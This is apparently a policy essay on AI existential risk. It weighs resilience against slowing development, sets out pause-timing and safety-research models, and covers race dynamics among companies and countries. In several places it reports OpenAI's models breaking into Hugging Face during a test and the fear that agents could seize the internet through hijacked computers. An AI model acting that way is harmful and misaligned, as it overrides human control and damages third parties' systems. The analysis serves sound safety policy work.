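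The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no similar past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to derive a figure. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend resilience, or preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. The measures they propose include better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. More recently, they and Rishi Bommasani called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

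The best argument for these measures is that they are useful whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 50 percent. Supporters think drastic restrictions could do a lot of damage if the fears behind them are wrong. Keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or governments would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. Taleb and colleagues make a similar point about farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if everyone grows the same crop.

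Resilience can also change the choice in the running example. Suppose good preparation raised the value of the wrong order from 0 to 30, because people would survive and partly recover. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, the worst-case expectation of each order would be

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30 = 51

which is more than M's 40. People could then choose A or B without relying on even odds. But this works only if failure leaves someone to recover. If the wrong order means extinction, its value stays at 0 and M remains the better choice under this rule. Resilience might still make extinction less likely, by stopping a smaller disaster from growing, and that would have to count as prevention.

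Resilience also depends on having time. Ord told 80,000 Hours that people are bad at regulating a technology before it arrives and much better at learning from its early, smaller harms, as they did with slow cars before there were fast ones. If AI research sped up so much that five years of progress took one, society might miss the early stages it would have learned from. Kapoor and Narayanan expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, which would give people time to adapt. They may be right about its effects on most of the economy, but models can do harm before any customer adopts them, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Expecting harm to come slowly is also a forecast, so relying on resilience still requires judging the risk.

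Taleb and colleagues argue that the less people trust their models, the more careful they should be about ruin. Suppose shocks follow a bell curve, and a disaster happens whenever a shock is more than three estimated standard deviations above average. If the estimate is right, the chance of disaster is about 0.13 percent. If the true standard deviation is twice the estimate, the chance is 6.7 percent, about fifty times higher. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept this and still object to basing policy on the 6.7 percent figure, since nobody knows the true variability. But the possibility of such an error makes it harder to defend preparing only for harms from which people can recover.

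## When to slow down if nobody knows how fast safety research works

Many people who want AI development to slow down disagree about when. Some would start now, others once AI can automate its own development, and others only when a superintelligence is nearly ready to launch. The best time depends largely on safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard, and nobody has measured it. Extra time does little good unless people can use it to lower the hazard.

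### Amodei's case for slowing down now

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came out in favour of pacing in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. Amodei thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

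Two things convinced Amodei. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, he writes, because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The first claim is disputable because Epoch AI's tests had shown no acceleration as of August, though Amodei also knows what happens inside Anthropic.

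His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where such agreements raise legal problems;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

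Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and had begun working with such evaluators by November. That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, and would place evaluators inside the companies. The law would also limit the speed of frontier development enough to rule out full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable, and wants companies to keep training models, but more slowly.

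Amodei's argument about 2023 rests on his view that a year of safety research achieves far more now than it did then. That is plausible, but someone could use the same argument to postpone the slowdown again, since researchers will probably learn more from the models of 2028 than from today's. He has to answer that waiting until then is too dangerous, so his case depends on his figure of 6 to 12 months. The argument also overlooks protection that depends more on time than on technology. Researchers would have learned little about today's models from a slowdown in 2023, but governments could have had three more years to train inspectors and write laws.

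### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow its own companies:

| Option | Example | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements to frontier models | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies could prepare training data for later |
| Set minimum shares of computing power ("compute floors") | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak |
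| Allow only older models to do AI research | Models must have finished training nine months earlier | Auditors must recognise AI research when they see it |
| Limit the risk each company may cause | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Assessors have to estimate the risk |

The paper suggests starting with the simplest option and moving towards the risk limit, which it favours if governments can carry it out competently. It advises against combining compute floors with the rule about older models.

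Companies would have to publish their required safety research because regulators can't easily tell it apart from research that makes AI more capable. If a company used the share of its research set aside for safety to improve its models instead, it would pay the whole cost and have to publish the results for its competitors to use.

The group's main concern is the takeoff period, which runs from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. It wants most of the extra time to come late in that period, because going too fast is most dangerous then and the AI systems of that stage could help with alignment and government. A fixed share of computing power adds most of its time at the beginning. A risk limit would let companies move quickly when it is safe and slow down when it isn't. It would also reward a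 company for withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design.

The group admits that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The limit is also extremely lax by ordinary standards. American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about the time of the Automated Coder, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some members think starting today would clearly do good on average, while others think it would make no difference or help slightly. All of them want to try out moderate limits now, partly because if a government waits until everyone agrees that the Automated Coder has arrived, companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

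### Bostrom's pause before deployment

Bostrom would also use the extra time late, after AGI becomes possible but before anyone deploys it fully. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the best pause using the same stages of safety progress as Bostrom's model of safety tests. Before AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know which design will matter, so the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year. The first four months with the real system cut the risk by 30 percent in total, which would take seven years at 5 percent a year.

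The table gives the best length of pause after AGI becomes possible, for people who know the risk and run no tests. The columns show the risk of AGI if someone could launch it today. In these scenarios, the risk falls by 5 percent a year before AGI.

| Years until AGI is possible | 5% risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
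| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | none | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The same few numbers recur because they mark the points where progress slows. Waiting is worthwhile while progress is fast and often stops being worthwhile as soon as it slows.

Bostrom also models a case in which people can choose how soon AGI becomes possible. If AGI is ten years away and would carry a 50 percent risk if launched today, the best plan in the model is to reach it at once and then pause for 1.3 years before launching. The benefit of ten years of slow safety progress would be smaller than the loss from deaths during those years. If the risk is 95 percent, the best time to launch is about when AGI would have arrived anyway.

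This advice to hurry depends on the person-affecting view and on the assumed four months of very fast progress. The four months are a reasonable guess, but nobody can check them before AGI exists. The advice also assumes that people can hold a finished AGI for months without much added danger. If systems close to AGI doubled everyone's death rate, the best pause at a 20 percent risk in the table's first row would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

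### A ceiling and a deadline

The economist Li Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Total computing power doubles every six months. Stronger models also speed up the research that produces their successors.

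Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both state risk and step risk:

hazard = (state risk + step risk) × e^(−S)

where both risks are rates per month before any protection. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later model.

The regulator promises to cap the hazard and to limit the delay. In Gan's example, the cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The limit on delay is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This limit represents the threat from a foreign rival, which the AI Futures Project thinks would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

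Both promises can fail if safety research is weak. In Gan's example, running the final model without protection would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. S must reach at least the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 4.05, to bring the hazard down to the ceiling.

There is a limit to how fast people can build that knowledge. Gan estimates a "fitted" productivity at which a month of research at the usual 5 percent share adds 0.086 to S, removing 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Moving all computing power into safety research multiplies its share by 20 but speeds up learning only 2.74 times, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. S can therefore grow by at most 0.236 a month. If a is the true productivity as a fraction of the fitted value, the minimum learning time is

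4.05 / (0.236 × a) ≈ 17.2 / a months

Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, which leaves 30 months for learning. The learning time fits only if productivity, a, is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57. If a may be lower, no rule can guarantee both promises, whatever the order of the work.

Relaxing the promises lowers the required productivity less than one might expect. Doubling the ceiling lowers it only to 0.47, because the hazard then has to be halved just one fewer time. Allowing a second year of delay lowers it to 0.41.

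### Learning first

No policy can get below 0.57, but that minimum unrealistically assumes that safety research uses all the computing power for all 30 months. Gan therefore looks for a policy that also leaves room for development. Under this policy, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the full-speed development path one year late.

This is possible because the company's computing power quadruples in a year. It can then repeat its original research with 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50, and the rest goes to safety research. The policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

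At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed at the fitted productivity. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services overall, but they would receive nothing for the first 30 months. A company or government would find that very hard to accept.

Better knowledge of safety productivity would greatly reduce the services lost by keeping the promises. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could shorten the learning period to seven and a half months and leave customers 39 percent of computing power afterwards. The loss would fall to 4.1 percent of services over five years.

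The risk also depends heavily on how a company obeys the ceiling. Instead of learning first, it could run at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slow down just enough to stay there and put the freed computing power into safety research. At the fitted productivity, this leaves a 64.5 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2 percent for learning first for a year, even though both delay development by a year. A monthly limit restricts the total risk only loosely, since 30 months at this ceiling would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A government that adopted the AI Futures Project's risk limit should therefore limit the total risk too.

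### Where the numbers come from

All these results rest on judgments rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent risk, the year of lead and the number of companies. It also guessed that a well-run risk limit would reduce that risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats the reduction as if it came from a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that safety research would have to learn at 8.3 percent a month to achieve it. At that rate, a year of learning reduces the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The year of waiting adds 0.018, which brings the total to 0.511, equivalent to a 40 percent risk.

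The "fitted" productivity of research is therefore inferred from a guess about policy. The thresholds are also very close together when expressed as monthly progress. The promises cannot be kept if a month of ordinary safety research removes less than about 4.8 percent of later hazard, and Gan's policy keeps them if a month removes at least 5.8 percent. Nobody can measure the effect of safety research nearly that precisely.

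Some of the results hold under different guesses. If the risk at full speed is 25 or 5 percent instead of 75, and the ceiling falls in proportion, the thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but learning first then means losing 43 percent of five-year services. Whatever the numbers, meeting a strict limit on danger requires a certain amount of knowledge, and anyone who promises to meet it by a fixed date assumes that research can produce that knowledge in time.

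### Why an early month can be worth more

Gan finds that an extra month is worth more early than late, at least in a simple benchmark where the company pauses and then continues exactly as it would have done. Gan finds this even though three-quarters of the danger at full speed in the example comes in the last three of the 18 months, which seems to support the AI Futures Project's wish for extra time late in the takeoff.

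Let A be the hazard still ahead, m the safety knowledge gained in a month, and w the monthly hazard of keeping the current model while development stands still. A short pause then saves

mA − w

per month. Early on, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly harmless. Later, new knowledge has less left to protect, and waiting itself has become dangerous. With the usual amount of safety research, Gan's formulas give:

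| Month of takeoff | Hazard still ahead | Removed by a month's learning | Added by a month's waiting | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A pause stops being worthwhile just before month 16. If the company moves its capability research into safety work during the pause, it learns about twice as fast, but the pause still stops being worthwhile before month 17.

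Two things could favour waiting. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, as Bostrom and the AI Futures Project expect, and knowledge about early models may not apply to later ones. Gan tests both with a 12-month pause in which capability research gives way to safety research:

| Safety productivity at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | If it starts at the best time |
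|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Neither change makes much difference alone, but together they shift the best time to start slowing down to the middle of the takeoff. Even then, starting immediately is only three percentage points worse.

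This doesn't refute Bostrom, because he assumes a far larger change. In his first four months with AGI, safety work reduces risk 11 to 23 times as fast as before, while Gan considers at most a threefold increase. Bostrom also treats waiting with a finished AGI as fairly safe, whereas in Gan's example a model near the end of the takeoff is so dangerous that the danger of holding it for a month can outweigh the benefit of the research. Choosing between them therefore requires judging whether developers could secure such a model well enough to study it, which the Hugging Face incident gives some reason to doubt.

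A pause can also come too late to keep a promise that the hazard will stay below a ceiling. At full speed, the hazard in Gan's example passes the ceiling in month 13. A regulator who waits longer than that has broken the promise, even if a pause would still lower the total risk.

### When slowing down adds risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's accounting shows what happens if safety research achieves nothing. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, the cumulative risk is

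X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where δ(A) is the hazard at level A and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances through it. Halving the speed over some range doubles the time spent there, and so doubles the risk from that range. The only exception is a future in which the risk adds up without limit anyway.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that growth can make people safer indirectly. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Faster growth makes this happen sooner. This is a good argument about technology in general over many decades, but it assumes that governments regulate well, and an 18-month takeoff would leave governments little time to respond to the new wealth. Their 2024 paper is also about speeding up all technology equally, while a pacing rule can slow capability research and speed up safety research.

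Gan applies the same accounting to the AI Futures Project's proposals. The table shows how each rule changes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, in percentage points. The first four rules delay development by at most a year, and the last doesn't delay it at all.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −59 | −15 | +5.4 |
| Year's pause, with research computing power moved to safety | −55 | −21 | −4.9 |
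| Year's pause, with all computing power serving customers | −12 | −6 | −3.6 |
| Only older models do AI research | −7 | +12 | +17 |
| More safety research at customers' expense | −29 | −7 | 0 |

Under Gan's version of the compute floors, capability research gets 7.7 percent of computing power instead of 50, and the takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, the longer takeoff adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, so the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 80 percent.

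The increase is fairly small because the floors add most of their time early, when models are least dangerous. The AI Futures Project dislikes the floors for this reason. It prefers the timing of the rule about older models, which slows development most near the end. That timing helps most if safety research is highly productive, but it also means the rule does the most harm if the research fails.

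Even so, early action isn't safe under every rule. A ceiling fixes the hazard and lets the delay vary, so weak research can make the delay very long. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, a company that slows down only when it reaches Gan's ceiling would fall 52 months behind. Its total risk would also be 20 points higher than at full speed, since a low hazard over many months can add up to more than a high hazard over a few. Compute floors instead fix the delay in advance and let the risk vary.

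### Unused computing power

An early pause lowers the risk in the table even when safety research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing while the company waits. When development resumes, the company has more computing power and passes through the dangerous levels faster. For a 12-month pause at the start, waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster passage afterwards reduces it by 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company then has to wait with a more dangerous model.

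Many people draw the opposite conclusion about accumulated computing power, because they worry that a company could use it to advance explosively once a pause ends, before anyone can understand the new systems. The AI Futures Project raises this worry mainly about international agreements, which might last for years and leave a lot of computing power free for a sudden takeoff. Bostrom adds that better algorithms could accumulate too. In an extreme case, people might eventually be able to build superintelligence on consumer hardware, where no government could control it.

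Whether faster progress after a pause helps or harms depends on how step risk responds to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard from new developments grow with speed raised to a power, ζ. Covering the same distance twice as fast takes half as long, so the total step risk changes by a factor of

2^ζ / 2 = 2^(ζ − 1)

Gan assumes that ζ = 1, where speed makes no difference to the step risk. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the step risk. This might happen if running several dangerous experiments at once left no time to learn from any of them. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest speed is then limited, but still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

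Nobody knows ζ for AI research, but a value above 1 seems likely when AI does the research faster than people can check it. Gan acknowledges that the benefit of an early pause might then disappear. The policy of learning first avoids this problem by holding the company to its original pace after the pause and putting the spare computing power into safety research. This policy requires a regulator who can keep control after the pause. Requiring companies to serve customers in the meantime keeps the chips busy, but the companies could switch them back to capability research once the rule ends.

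### More safety research without a slowdown

The last row of Gan's table suggests a way to avoid much of the dispute about timing. If customers give up some computing power for safety research and capability research keeps its share, every model still arrives on its original date. The change can't add state risk by prolonging development, so if the safety research achieves nothing, customers lose some services but the risk stays the same.

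Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers shifting computing power from customer services to safety research, with proportionally more shifted early. Suppose customers may lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff. The shift then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the risk at full speed is lower. Among the rules Gan tested, also slowing capability research within the same limit on lost services reduces the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

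However, taking computing power for safety research from customers does not always sacrifice less than taking it from capability research. Slowing capability research delays better models and also delays when that research no longer needs its computing power. If customers could use all of that power straight away, they would lose a lot from the delay. If they couldn't, taking some of the safety budget from capability research would sacrifice less. The same is true if capability research already uses most of a company's computing power. One leading company's accounts suggest that this may be the case, since at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power goes to purposes other than serving paying customers.

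A regulator can set such shares without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan finds that committing early to a fixed division has little downside, unless the safety research also makes AI more capable. Much real research does both, so the AI Futures Project wants companies to begin with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it only if the published results show more progress on safety than on capability.

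## Choosing when rivals and allies also choose

The calculations so far mostly assume that one decision-maker picks the path. In practice, several companies and governments develop AI, and any of them can go ahead without asking the others. They may end up on a path none of them wanted, even if they all mean well.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five laboratories could each take a step that is in fact too dangerous. Each wants what is best for everyone, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the step safe. The chance that at least one of them takes it is

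1 − (1 − 0.10)^5 = 0.41

or 41 percent. With 20 laboratories it would be 88 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. As with the optimizer's curse, the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high.

The same arithmetic applies when anyone can block a good plan. If a good pause needs all five laboratories, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause fails 41 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. AI development has both problems, because one company can go ahead alone and a full pause needs everyone. These problems also make it less likely that people can act on what they learn, which largely determines whether waiting is worthwhile.

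Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people reduce how often they act alone by just enough to cancel the group's bias. One way to do this is to share evidence before deciding. People who can't communicate can instead ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had good reason to reject it. In the paper's example, the errors in people's estimates vary as much as the true values do. A single actor should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero, but each of four actors should require an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero.

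People can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide. In the example of the five laboratories, a majority vote would wrongly approve the step only if at least three of them made the mistake, and the probability of that is 0.9 percent. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the next year. A vote helps much less if the errors aren't independent. If all five laboratories rely on the same faulty safety test, the chance of a wrong decision is 10 percent with or without a vote.

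Deferring to the group is a mistake if the group is already too reluctant to act. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have opposed leaking the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may historically have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would make things worse.

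Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that institutions often correct for the curse. A chemist can put forward a promising malaria drug despite some doubts, because later trials will look for side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three. The curse is a good reason for a company to hesitate before launching a superintelligence that others think unsafe, but a much weaker reason for an employee to keep quiet about a safety problem, since other people can still check the employee's claim.

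A vote among the leading AI companies also leaves out many sceptics, because people who thought advanced AI too dangerous to build probably never founded an AI company. Deferring to national law creates the same problem between countries, because the most optimistic country can still go ahead.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related trap, "benevolent preemption", in which a developer races because it thinks its rivals are less careful. Several developers can believe this about one another and all speed up, though they can't all be right.

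### Racing to the precipice

The unilateralist's curse arises even among people with the same goals. Race models add a prize for coming first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each have a capability, c, and choose a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − E, where E is enmity.

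Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by cutting its safety level to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − E)s. The follower therefore holds back only if

s ≤ Δ / E

and the leader takes precautions up to that level but no further. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's AI is certain to be safe if E is 0.2 or less. It has a 50 percent chance of being safe if E is 0.4, and only a 20 percent chance if each team thinks the other's victory as bad as a disaster.

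According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, more teams, more enmity and more information can each increase the danger. Suppose there are two teams, enmity (E) is 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent risk. If both capabilities are public, the average lead is one-third and the average risk rises to 67 percent, because teams that discover they are nearly level take very few precautions.

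The danger shrinks if skill matters much more than risk-taking, because a team that is behind then can't catch up by cutting safety. The model also has each team choose only once, so no team can reward a rival for restraint or punish it for a lack of restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people responded to their opponents' earlier choices, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A laboratory game is weak evidence about AI companies, but it suggests that the model should account for rivals' earlier behaviour.

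### Racing for a prize not worth having

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

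A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Four firms have equal chances of winning. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 60, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. Each firm can expect

0.25 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = −17.5

so all four would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −30, because it still faces the catastrophe and has given up its chance of winning. Dropping out makes sense only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 50 percent to below about 29 percent.

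This might explain why some AI executives build the technology while asking governments to regulate it. As Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago (2026), common rules would relieve the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety. The model also suggests that a firm can make the race safer by credibly committing to caution, since its competitors should then slow down too. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it may also make AGI safer. All this assumes that coming first is enormously valuable. If later firms could still earn good profits, there would be less reason to race.

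### When companies might pace themselves

Companies can also watch one another and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed of development at any time, while the level of capability that is safe rises at a fixed rate. If the more advanced company goes above that level, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits.

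Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20 percent a year, its rival's lowers them by 10 percent, and the safe level rises at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both keep to the safe pace, profits grow by 5 percent. If the leader keeps to the safe pace while its rival races to catch up, the leader's profits don't grow at all. What the firms do depends on the yearly hazard of being above the safe level, which for simplicity is constant here:

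- below 5 percent, they race, because the extra growth is worth the risk to both;
- between 5 and 10 percent, they are better off pacing together, but each will race if it expects the other to;
- above 10 percent, always racing no longer makes sense, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

Faster progress on safety and greater patience also favour pacing. In the middle range, the outcome depends on what companies expect of one another, so public statements might help. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that after Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down.

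Statements are not enough if companies can hide their progress. A company that keeps new models secret for a year can race all that time before anyone responds, and then keep its lead. In the middle range, pacing may hold only if secret models become public soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators inside the companies, which Anthropic has started to accept. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model teams learn each other's strength and then choose only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival breaks its word. Transparency is thus more likely to help if companies have agreed on how to respond to what they see.

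The model's most doubtful assumption is that both firms know the hazard. If the true hazard is 12 percent but one firm believes it is 4 percent, that firm will race, and the unilateralist's curse applies again. Another assumption is that safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need stronger AI systems to study, pacing would slow their work and be less attractive.

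### Racing laboratories under a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster competing companies go than they would under a common rule. It uses the same takeoff as Gan's model of a risk ceiling and a deadline, but several companies choose how much computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at one company ruins them all, and arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

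A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough cumulative hazard. For an industry acting together, 0.0025 is enough to compensate for receiving its profits a month later. When three companies race, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the figure triples to 0.0075. Each also hopes to take the prize from the other two, which raises the figure to

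0.0075 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

Here 0.075 measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, 2 is the number of rivals, and 0.5 is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. A month's delay must therefore improve safety 33 times as much to be worthwhile for a racing company as it would for the industry as a whole.

| Case | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
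| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |

A government that fears foreign rivals won't accept a 69-month takeoff, so the common rule with a one-year limit is probably the most relevant to policy. It still lowers the risk from three racing companies by 28 percentage points.

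Safety standards alone reduce risk less than one might hope. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the risk only from 75 to about 54 percent, because the companies offset part of the added safety by racing harder.

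If one company slows down alone, the industry gets only part of the benefit that a common rule would bring. When one of three companies slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a company keeps without winning, but speed up if it is worth less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to follow a cautious firm, but whether they do depends on what the firms are competing for.

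In Gan's model, the race ends if every company publishes its capability research immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research makes the frontier they all share more dangerous, so they slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Gan recognises that real companies publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would also read the results.

Gan chose the value of 0.075, rather than measuring it, so that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research. If the prize depended half as much on speed, the risk from racing would be 49 percent instead of 75 percent. In the model, companies also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, which makes an extreme race look more attractive than it would be. If safety research achieved nothing, even a common rule wouldn't slow development, because delay would only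 add exposure to risk.

### Agreements between countries

A common rule within one country doesn't bind other countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. In this model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops, because the follower progresses mostly by copying the leader and has less left to copy as it gets closer.

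If both countries pause, each still has a reason to cheat. Inspections can deter cheating if each country has time to respond once it discovers a violation. The agreement can hold as long as neither country loses more from the necessary inspections than it gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later could advance faster. In Gan's example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7 months over two years. The agreement can last only while that time is at least 6.9 months, and it drops below this level after 18.9 months.

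| Terms of the agreement | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Basic agreement | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't begin |

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than any of these periods. Gan had to assume how much each country values cooperation and how long the leader would need to gain a decisive advantage by cheating, so this doesn't show that the plan would fail. But it does show that negotiators should look for cheaper inspections and faster responses before a long pause begins. Two equally advanced countries would have even less time to respond. In the model, both countries can always fall back into racing, so a workable agreement may still never start.

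### How a pause can backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. The most familiar worry is that development would continue elsewhere, especially in China. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to distil (use to train their own) and weaker algorithms to steal. The United States could also relax its limits if China sped up.

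In Gan's model the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader, which fits this argument. But Gan derived that figure from the AI Futures Project's own estimates of China's lag and catch-up time, so it isn't independent support. The model also gives a reason for caution about the group's favourite rule, a monthly risk limit. If the follower keeps racing, the limit makes the leading country safer but increases the risk to the world, because most of the delay comes late in the takeoff, when AI is very capable and the follower can catch up. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly.

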